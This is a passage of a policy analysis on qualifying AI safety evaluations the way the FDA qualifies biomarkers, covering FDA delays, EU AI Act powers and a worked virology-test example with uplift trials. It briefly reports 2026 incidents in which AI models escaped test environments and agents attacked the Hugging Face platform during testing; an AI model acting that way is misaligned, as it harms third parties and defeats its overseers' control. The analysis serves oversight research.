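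Both studies come from organizations that would like faster reviews. Collins and colleagues work for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, and Yang and colleagues work mainly for the drug company Genentech. Anyone can check their dates against the FDA's public records, so their interests matter more in their explanations of the delays. For instance, Collins and colleagues suggest that the program may not suit surrogate endpoints, citing the median of 47 months that applicants took to prepare plans for them. That median comes from four projects, and these plans should take longer anyway because surrogate endpoints need stronger evidence.

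### The time it takes to gather evidence

Applicants typically spend 32 months on a plan before most of the studies it describes begin. Applicants first have to find out what data exist, get permission to use them and work out what is missing. The FDA does not fund this work, which took up much of the bone density team's time.

Applicants are under no pressure to hurry, either. Yang and colleagues point out that the FDA charges no submission fees and sets no deadline for the next submission, so a group can leave its project at the letter stage for years. Collins and colleagues think that applicants are still preparing plans for many of the 30 biomarker projects at that stage, but some projects have probably stalled without being formally withdrawn. The large share of projects at this first stage is therefore weak evidence that the FDA is slow.

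Uncertainty about what the agency will accept makes the work take longer. Michael Montalto of Amgen, who helped take AIM-NASH through qualification when he was PathAI's chief scientific officer, complained of this at a Friends of Cancer Research meeting in February 2026. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification*, a survey funded by two drug industry associations before the Cures Act, had already called for consistent levels of evidence for each type of biomarker.

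Narrow contexts of use add further work. Friends of Cancer Research says the FDA often defines the context narrowly to manage uncertainty. Extending it later, even to a closely related disease, may require repeating much of the process. An applicant may also spend years on a biomarker and then receive a context of use that does not match the trials it had in mind.

Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on data science and AI, suggests separating the two kinds of validation, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. The FDA would qualify the measuring method once, for every company, and each company would then show only that the measurement is clinically meaningful in its own disease. This resembles the first of the four tiers that Friends of Cancer Research proposed.

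### Reviewers without a budget or a deadline

Drug companies pay the FDA fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress renews every five years. In return, the agency commits to goals for reviewing applications, in a letter it negotiates with the industry. Qualification has no such funding. The specialists needed to judge a biomarker mostly work in the divisions that review drugs, where they also review applications that have deadlines under PDUFA.

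In December 2025, FDA representatives said at a meeting on the next user-fee agreement that qualification projects are delayed when staff shortages make these specialists unavailable. The agency had recently lost many employees. Montalto said the lack of dedicated staff had led to long gaps between the stages of the AIM-NASH review. Fakhouri said tools that include AI can also be delayed because the drug center may send the submission to the device center, which eventually sends it back.

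The FDA can get outside help but seldom does. In the first five years of the Cures Act, it used external scientific experts for only three requests. The biomarker program sometimes consults individual experts, but it does not routinely convene independent advisory committees like the one that voted on MRD in myeloma.

Congress also gave the FDA no deadlines for qualification. The agency's targets come from guidance, and it faces no penalty for missing them. A manager with only one available specialist will presumably assign that person to a drug application that has a review goal rather than to a biomarker package that has none. Friends of Cancer Research likewise suspects that fee-funded work takes priority over qualification.

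The current user-fee agreement created a pilot program for companies to work with the FDA on developing new endpoints for rare diseases. But a company can take part only with a drug already in development, and the FDA's acceptance of the endpoint may not extend to other drugs. The industry has been more willing to support work on measures tied to its own products.

### Who pays for a tool that everyone can use

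A qualified tool is a public good, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the evidence. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for many years, said in a 2016 FDA video that "there's really no one in charge of developing" biomarkers. The FDA's *Making Biomarker Development Successful* appeals to companies to add biomarkers to their trials and share the data, and to patient groups to lead projects.

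Early drafts of the Cures Act included a second pathway in which companies could have kept their evidence private, according to John Stone, who helped write the act as a congressional staff member. The industry favored it, but the FDA opposed it because of the resources it would need. Stone thinks enthusiasm for qualification faded once lawmakers dropped the private pathway. Fakhouri says that universities and small technology companies also hesitate to apply because they would have to disclose proprietary information about their tools.

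Montalto described two further deterrents. Companies that make diagnostic tools have a commercial reason to seek qualification, but after five years of review the technology may be outdated and the market gone. Drug companies are nervous about including an unproven biomarker in a trial because a bad result could count against the drug.

These weak incentives help explain why there are so few applicants and why so many make slow progress, but not why the FDA took a median of 14 months to review plans it already had. The shortage of staff and the lack of binding deadlines are more likely causes of that delay.

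### The FDA's reply and the planned changes

Sekar and Siegel gave the FDA's view in *Advancing Biomarker Qualification* (2026), published in the same journal as the study by Collins and colleagues. According to Friends of Cancer Research's summary of their reply, the FDA acknowledges that limited resources and competing priorities can affect review times and is working to improve the program's operations and its contact with applicants. The agency has also described common mistakes in writing a context of use and published more advice on what to include in a letter of intent. Better letters could save time, since the FDA accepted only 63 of the 118 it received in the first five years of the Cures Act.

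The next user-fee agreement, PDUFA VIII, may provide more money. Minutes from January 8, 2026, record that the FDA and the industry had agreed on draft language about drug development tools, but the minutes do not give the terms. The current agreement runs until September 2027, so applicants are unlikely to benefit before then. If user fees funded qualification, drug companies would be helping to pay for decisions about how the FDA judges their drugs, although they already pay for much of its drug review.

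Woodcock told the February 2026 meeting that patient groups, professional societies and companies would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years because the FDA had lost staff.

On May 12, 2026, the FDA announced a "biomarker incubator" to pool data on biomarkers the agency needs for its own decisions, including ones nobody has proposed for qualification. The first project concerns six substances in urine that may reveal kidney damage from drugs. C-Path already has a database on such markers, and the FDA asked companies and universities to contribute data on individual patients with identifying details removed. AgencyIQ reports that the agency wants to learn how to combine results from laboratories that used different tests and formats.

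The incubator addresses the public-good problem more directly than faster reviews would, because the FDA would do some of the work that no company wants to pay for. But contributing data is voluntary, so companies can still keep their results private. Pooling data also does not shorten the review queue unless the agency hires more specialists.

### Which delays would recur for AI evaluations

Analytical validation would be much faster for AI evaluations. C-Path needed blood samples from hundreds of people, whereas a tester can run an evaluation on the same model hundreds of times within days, then reword the questions and run it again. Researchers could also try a new evaluation on older models, if developers have kept them available.

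Validation that depends on people would remain slow, even though models answer in seconds. In an uplift trial, researchers have to recruit participants, give them time to do the task and grade what they produce. A panel of experts has to write questions, mark answers independently and settle disagreements. Newer models may also come out before the trial ends, leaving the regulator with good evidence about a model that few people still use.

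Fakhouri's idea of separating the two kinds of validation therefore seems more useful for AI than for medicine. A regulator could confirm within weeks that a test gives consistent scores, then, after the trials are finished, determine what a score means for a particular decision.

Staff shortages would probably recur. The few specialists who can judge a virology test would also be needed when a company wants to release a model next month, and the release would seem more urgent. A separate budget for qualification would help. The largest AI developers could easily afford to fund it through fees, but a regulator that relied on a few companies for income might find it hard to refuse their requests.

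Binding deadlines would help only if they were much shorter than the FDA's targets, which allow 19 months, because several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A regulator could shorten the process by reviewing results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete package.

Narrow contexts of use would cause more trouble for AI evaluations than they do in medicine, because the regulator would receive a request to extend the context of use each time a new generation of models came out.

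AI developers would have more reason than drug companies to pay for shared evidence in some ways, and less in others. There are so few frontier developers that each would receive a larger share of the benefit, and they could more easily agree on how to split the cost. But an AI developer gains little from a qualified test unless the law already requires the developer to prove something before release, whereas a drug company that relies on bone density avoids an expensive fracture trial. A developer might also worry, like the drug companies that Montalto described, that the results would count against its product. A regulator with access to the models could pay for the studies itself, which the FDA could rarely afford to do when the evidence came from trials with thousands of patients.

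## Regulatory decisions that an AI evaluation could be qualified for

The FDA qualifies a tool for a particular decision, such as whether a trial may enroll a patient. An AI regulator would likewise have to name a decision before it could judge whether a test was good enough. By late 2026, European and US state laws provided for several decisions about frontier models, and companies made others under their own safety rules. None of the laws appears to name a test that every developer must run.

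In the table below, a false positive is a result that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and a false negative is one that makes it look safer.

| Decision | Who decides | Trigger | Present role of evaluations | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a model as a systemic risk (EU) | European Commission | Heavy use of computing power in training, or abilities near the frontier | One factor among several | Extra duties for an ordinary model | A dangerous model escapes those duties |
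| Require safeguards, or restrict or recall a model (EU) | European Commission | Necessity, for example after an official evaluation raises serious concern | Central, but with no prescribed test | Users lose a useful model | A dangerous model stays on the market |
| Judge a developer's own testing (EU) | The Commission's AI Office | The model's classification as a systemic risk | Required; the developer chooses the tests | Needless safeguards | Developer and regulator overlook the same risk |
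| Publish safety rules and risk assessments (California, New York) | The developer, subject to state enforcement | Work on a frontier model, or its release | The developer chooses tests and reports on them | Needless alarm and delay | False reassurance |
| Audit a developer (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor | The state's audit requirement | Probably part of what the auditor reviews | Money spent on a problem that doesn't exist | An audit that misses a real one |
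| Apply the strictest safeguards (company rules) | The developer | A danger level that the company defined | Main evidence, with expert judgment | Delayed release or restricted access | Criminals gain a dangerous ability |

### Which models count as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

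Under the current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which are identified by methods that include benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold is a surrogate, since it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

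The Commission can also designate a model that doesn't meet these conditions if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from its panel of independent scientists that is unrelated to FDA qualification. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One is benchmarks and evaluations, and the others are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users.

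Article 51 also directs the Commission to add benchmarks when the existing thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. This power comes closer to qualification than anything else in the Act, because the Commission could publicly name a test and apply it to every developer. According to *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The recital gives no figure for "strong", just as Congress gave none for the "scientific merit" that the FDA must assess.

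*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to choose such a measure. It relies on a statistical method called principal components analysis. Researchers run many models on a diverse set of benchmarks, and the method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible:

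capability = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*ₙ × scoreₙ

If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming and reading, one or a few sums of their benchmark scores account for most of the variation between models. The regulator can then use these sums to compare a new model with the most advanced ones without relying on any single benchmark.

A measure like this could be good evidence of general ability but poor evidence of risk. The weights reflect what benchmarks have in common, so an unusual skill in one field has little effect on the total. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input, and a model trained heavily on them might be dangerous despite a middling overall score. The Commission would need separate evidence that the measure predicts harm, just as the bone density researchers needed evidence about fractures.

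The legal standard also changes as models improve, because the preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fixed cut-off would therefore cover more models each year. If the cut-off rose with the most advanced models, it would no longer cover older models, even though they had become no safer. A benchmark qualified for this decision would need a rule for updating the cut-off as well as the questions.

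Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than designating a model by mistake, which favors a low cut-off. A developer whose model the Commission designates by mistake pays for extra testing and security but can ask for a reassessment. If the Commission misses a dangerous model, nobody may notice until it causes harm. How much evidence a benchmark needs would depend on whether the Commission relies on it alone or weighs it with the other six criteria.

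### Evaluations by the Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has had the power to evaluate models itself. The Commission's *Article 92* allows this when a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying with the law, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model.

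Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

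The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. Evaluators may get every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights and the machines that host it. The experts' independence depends partly on whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. But the chapter on evaluations does not name a test, a scoring method or a standard of validity.

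Two of the rules affect secret tests. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the evaluators can keep the questions from the developer. But if the Commission later moves to fine the developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The Commission can limit access to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not share the documents with their client. In exceptional circumstances, it may withhold a document even from them. This seems a workable compromise between keeping a test secret and letting a company contest the test's validity, and the FDA's qualification law has nothing so specific.

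Qualifying tests in advance would help the AI Office in such a dispute. A company facing a recall would have less reason to claim that officials had invented a test to catch it. The Office could also act faster. The July regulation lets it order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. An argument over whether the test is valid could use up the time that interim measures are meant to save. But the Office must be free to test for dangers that no qualified test covers.

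So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mätzler's date is probably right, because he is a lawyer who represents AI developers in Europe and saw the process firsthand. Some of the requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

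On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said information requests always come first and investigations could follow. As of early December, the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92.

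It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, an official evaluation would usually come after release, when a false negative would already have exposed the public.

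### Duties that leave the choice of test to the developer

Developers of systemic-risk models must also run their own evaluations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Under the provisions quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a developer may for now rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance. Once Europe has a harmonised standard (an official technical standard written to support a law), a developer that follows it will be presumed to have met the duties the standard covers.

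This presumption works much like the FDA's rule that any company may rely on a qualified tool. If a harmonised standard included a particular virology test, every developer could use the test without defending the choice. But the presumption would establish only that the developer had tested properly, not that a model with a low score was safe. A standard might also specify only a procedure, such as how to document a test, without addressing whether the test's questions are valid.

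The code of practice already gives developers a reason to adopt a recognized test voluntarily. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, and that Virkkunen spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

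California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. They must also summarize their assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Neither state approves models before release, and developers choose their own tests.

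The audits under Illinois's law, which begin in 2028, could create more demand for qualified tests. An auditor who must judge whether a developer assessed its model properly needs a standard to compare the assessment with. Without one, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same test, as two FDA centers did about the heart failure questionnaire. An audit that checked only whether the developer followed its own procedures would avoid this problem, but the public would learn little about the model from it.

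Companies also make decisions that no law prescribes. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI defined the level, chose the evidence and made the decision itself. A company could adopt a qualified test for such a decision by writing it into its framework. In California, where a developer must follow its published framework, that voluntary choice would then become partly binding.

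A company might welcome this if it expected competitors to use the same test. A developer that adopts a strict test alone risks delaying its models while others release comparable ones. A qualified test would also make a bad result harder to explain away, which some companies would see as a disadvantage.

### Who could qualify a test

None of the likely candidates appears to have a public procedure like the FDA's. The candidates with the most experience testing frontier models have little legal power over them.

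**The EU AI Office** has the strongest claim, because it makes decisions that a qualified test could serve, and the European Commission can add benchmarks to the law's criteria. It also has scientific help. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing and evaluation. Its weakness is staffing. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Urgent investigations could also take specialists away from qualification, as drug reviews do at the FDA.

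**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, so it is well suited to studying whether a test gives accurate and repeatable results. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. If it found a test valid, the finding would carry scientific weight, but a state or federal regulator would have to give it legal effect.

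The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and publishes evaluation research and software. It is not a regulator, and Britain has no law on frontier models that would impose duties based on its findings. It could supply evidence for a foreign regulator's decision, just as anyone can apply to the FDA. Christoph notes that the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network working on shared approaches to evaluation. A common file of evidence would spare each country from repeating the studies, even if each wrote its own context of use.

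**Licensed private verifiers.** Some proposals would have governments license private organizations to check AI developers. These verifiers could hire specialists faster than a government agency and would probably run many tests. But a verifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to prefer tests that its clients pass. It would be safer to let verifiers administer qualified tests and have a public body decide which tests qualify.

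A measurement institute could also handle the analytical validation and leave the rest to the regulator that makes the decision. This would keep the final judgment with the officials who must answer for a wrong decision.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

Proposals to copy the FDA usually concern its power to approve products. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes a detailed case for this based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compares foundation models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, and concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Because so many other products depend on these models, a single fault could also spread across the economy.

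The institute admires several features of the FDA's approach. Riskier and more novel products get more scrutiny. The developer agrees on a testing protocol with the agency, then has to prove that the product is safe and effective. The FDA can inspect the company's data and continue to monitor the product after approval. The institute therefore recommends that regulators approve foundation models before they go on sale, and that some high-risk applications get a second review. It also wants outside auditors involved and regulators funded partly by industry fees.

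It also acknowledges that compliance costs could favor large companies, that the regulator might depend too much on the industry's own experts, and that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow uses, whereas a foundation model has many. The institute describes risk modeling for these models as poor or nonexistent, which is a problem for its own proposal. A regulator can demand proof of safety without knowing how to measure the risk, but it will have trouble specifying what proof is sufficient.

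Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a government veto based on the results. They argue that it works in medicine because of conditions that took decades to develop, and that frontier AI only partly meets those conditions.

| Condition | Medicine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to regulate | A particular molecule or device | Retraining or new software tools can change a model's risk, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
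| Identifiable companies | A known sponsor for each product | Few large developers at present, but many other companies adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Some harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that outside professionals help to run | Incomplete and inconsistent records |
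| Visible development | Sellers find it hard to avoid notice | Small projects could stay hidden, though large training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Still forming |

Carpenter and Ezell's objection about measurement is the most serious for anyone hoping to qualify a test. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial institutions' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave differently after release than it did during a test. A test can have either problem and still get a high reliability score.

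They leave open the possibility of approval regulation, since new laws or changes in the industry could supply the missing conditions. Some of this has happened in Europe, where officials can now demand access to a model's weights. But Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

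The incidents of 2026 also support Carpenter and Ezell's point that AI can be dangerous during development. An unapproved drug that stays in the laboratory harms few people, but OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during testing. Approval before sale would have come too late to prevent that attack, but it could stop a company from selling a model that had behaved this way.

### Qualifying tests without licensing models

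A regulator can qualify a test without the power to license the product that the test measures. The FDA qualifies tests and licenses products, but these are separate decisions. An AI evaluation could be qualified for use in classifying a model, deciding whether to investigate it further, or conducting an audit.

Some of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions matter less for this narrower task. A hidden laboratory can evade a licensing law, but it doesn't make a virology test less accurate. The regulator also doesn't need to anticipate every way a model might cause harm, because it can limit the context of use to one danger. It still has to specify which model versions a result covers and be able to check that the developer ran the test properly. If the developer reports only its most favorable run, qualification makes a misleading score more persuasive.

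Carpenter and Ezell raise a stronger objection in the same paper. They argue that the FDA can set rules for testing largely because it controls access to the market. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would because they need the agency's approval for current and later products. An AI regulator that could not block a product's release might qualify an excellent test and find that no developer chose to run it.

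Regulators can also use incentives other than the veto. Under European law, developers can already be fined for failing to carry out required evaluations, and those that follow a harmonised standard receive a presumption of compliance. The Commission can also run tests itself, including ones the developer would not have chosen. These incentives are probably weaker than the threat of losing an entire product, but a regulator can use them before it knows enough to decide which models are safe to sell.

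The easiest decision to start with may be whether a model needs closer examination, which could correct a false positive with little harm done. A false negative would be more serious, so a low score should never rule out an investigation prompted by other evidence.

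## A biology evaluation worked through as a candidate for qualification

Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer has to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and limits on who may use the model, against people who want to make biological weapons. The tool considered here is a test of laboratory troubleshooting, in which each question describes a failed experiment and the model has to work out what to do. The test is a surrogate for how much the model would actually help people in a laboratory.

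### Question tests and their expert baselines

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the nonprofit SecureBio. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they each took. The newest models scored 55% to 61% in spring 2026, about as well as teams of top virologists. Models had surpassed individual experts a year earlier. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

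A regulator needs to know why the experts' average was low before using it as a standard for judging models. These virologists presumably get their own experiments to work, so either the questions are much harder than ordinary laboratory problems or the answer key rejects answers that would work in practice. In either case, a model that outscores the virologists may not give better advice on laboratory work than they would.

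Scores also depend on the version of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model, uses a text-only version of the VCT with an expert reference score of 21.1% and counts 279 questions instead of 322. The report also includes a separate Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. LAB-Bench, another established test, covers factual knowledge and short tasks in biology.

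### A draft context of use

In the draft below, a low score on the test lets the developer skip further testing, and a high score means only that the testing goes ahead.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of questions that the model answers correctly on one named version of the test, with images included and a fixed answer key |
| Models covered | General-purpose models that work with text and images. Excludes models specialized in biological sequences and systems that operate laboratory equipment |
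| Decision | Whether the developer must test the model further for biological misuse before release |
| Elicitation | An independent evaluator runs the model with its filters off and its refusals removed, gives it web search and ordinary software, tries several documented prompting methods and reports the best result |
| Threshold | A score is low if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 22%, the expert average |
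| Role beside other evidence | A low score removes the duty to test further unless incident reports, other tests or expert concerns point to a danger. It does not justify weakening existing safeguards |
| Limits | Covers advice to people without laboratory training. Does not cover help to trained biologists, the design of new agents or access to materials |
| Expiry | One year, or earlier if the questions leak or a trial finds that a low-scoring model gives substantial help |

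A model counts as low if it answers at most 57 of the 322 questions correctly (17.7%). This threshold is provisional. It is based on the assumption that a model that troubleshoots worse than the average expert is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult experiment. The expert average comes from only about 36 people, who may not have taken the whole test.

The elicitation clause matters because a model can score badly by refusing to answer. Beam, for example, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, according to Reflection AI. Such refusals are weak evidence of what the model knows. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A regulator should therefore want a model's score with its safeguards removed.

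### What a low score and a high score would each have to prove

To accept the modest use, the regulator needs evidence that a model must be good at troubleshooting before it can help a beginner much, but it doesn't need to know how quickly the danger grows as scores rise. Experts could establish that the questions cover the failures beginners run into, and a few trials with weak models could check that none of them helps a beginner much. One clear counterexample would be enough to withdraw the qualification.

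The demanding use is a rule under which a high score alone triggers legal duties, such as installing filters or restricting access. For this, the regulator needs evidence that high-scoring models actually help people, and of the score at which that help becomes serious. A company could reasonably object that its model answers questions well but is useless to someone doing lab work.

Biologists disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) arranges laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Hands-on techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. A troubleshooting test measures the skills that take longest to learn, which are those a beginner would most need a model's help with. *Tacit Knowledge* (Olvera) describes even the simple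 techniques as difficult. Students sometimes attempt pipetting more than 50 times before it works, and they learn mostly from mentors and their own failures.

If Olvera is right, a high score overstates the danger but a low score is still reassuring, so the dispute is a serious obstacle only to the demanding use.

A wrongly reassuring low score would still be a worse mistake than imposing an unnecessary duty. The modest use is acceptable on limited evidence only because the draft keeps other safeguards in place and allows other evidence to override the score.

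The low-score rule has become less useful, though. METR notes that companies used to rely on models scoring below experts to help rule out danger, and that models now beat experts on most of these tests. The rule would mostly spare developers of smaller models from unnecessary testing. For the most capable models, regulators would still have to decide what a high score means, which is harder.

### The randomized trial

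*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

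Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or technical instruction. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

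Because of this, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that AI helps modestly, but they are less persuasive than a result on a primary endpoint chosen in advance.

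The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biology and biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues cite its forecasts of 27% success with AI and 12% without. People who knew how well models did on question tests overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory.

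### Why the models helped so little

The participants may have lacked the hands-on skill to follow good advice, or the advice may have been bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants had to choose materials and a method before any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill.

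The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice on these choices, and that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

This makes it risky to apply the trial's result to current models. The 41% is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been the more careful workers. SecureBio, whose staff took part in the reanalysis, also developed the VCT, so it has some interest in showing that the kind of knowledge the VCT tests matters in lab work.

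Users can also fail to get the best out of a model. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found the same weakness in a study done entirely on computers, where the models often did better alone than with a novice. The assisted novices scored 28% on the VCT, according to Hindustan Times. Across eight sets of biology tasks, they were still 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

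The factor was 4.16 on the computer but about 1.4 in the laboratory, which is the strongest reason not to accept written answers as the outcome. An uplift trial in which people answer questions is still a surrogate, though it is closer to real use than a model's own score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more help from AI than Hong and colleagues found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. But a feasible protocol is only a plan, and outsiders can't easily compare internal studies with a published trial.

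*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. By November 2026, no one appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

### The regression a regulator would need

For the demanding use, a regulator would have to do what the bone density researchers did and compare the surrogate with the outcome across many trials. Each trial would test one AI model and supply two numbers: the model's score on the question test, and its uplift, meaning the success rate of people who had the model divided by the success rate of people who didn't. The researchers would then fit a line:

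log(uplift) = *a* + *b* × score

A positive *b* would mean that higher-scoring models help people more. The regulator could then find the score at which the predicted uplift, allowing for uncertainty, becomes unacceptable.

The Hong trial doesn't quite supply even one data point for comparing scores with uplift. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and newer models became available partway through, so no single score corresponds to the uplift of 1.4.

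Suppose the models had all scored 40%. The trial alone cannot determine *b*, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose also that a second, equally precise trial finds an uplift of 2.8 for a model that scores 60%. The line through both points implies that uplift doubles with every 20 percentage points of score. Its *r*² is 1 only because a line fits any two points perfectly. Given the uncertainty in both trials, the second model's uplift could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.9 times the first's, so the researchers could not rule out that the higher-scoring model helps less.

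The next table shows how much additional trials would narrow the predictions. It assumes that results scatter around the true line about as much as the uncertainty in Hong's pooled estimate (a standard deviation of 0.32 on the natural logarithm scale), and that the next model's score is in the middle of the range already tested.

| Trials in the regression | Factor by which the next trial's uplift could differ from the prediction (95% range) |
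|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible to estimate from the fit |
| 3 | More than 100 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 2.1 |

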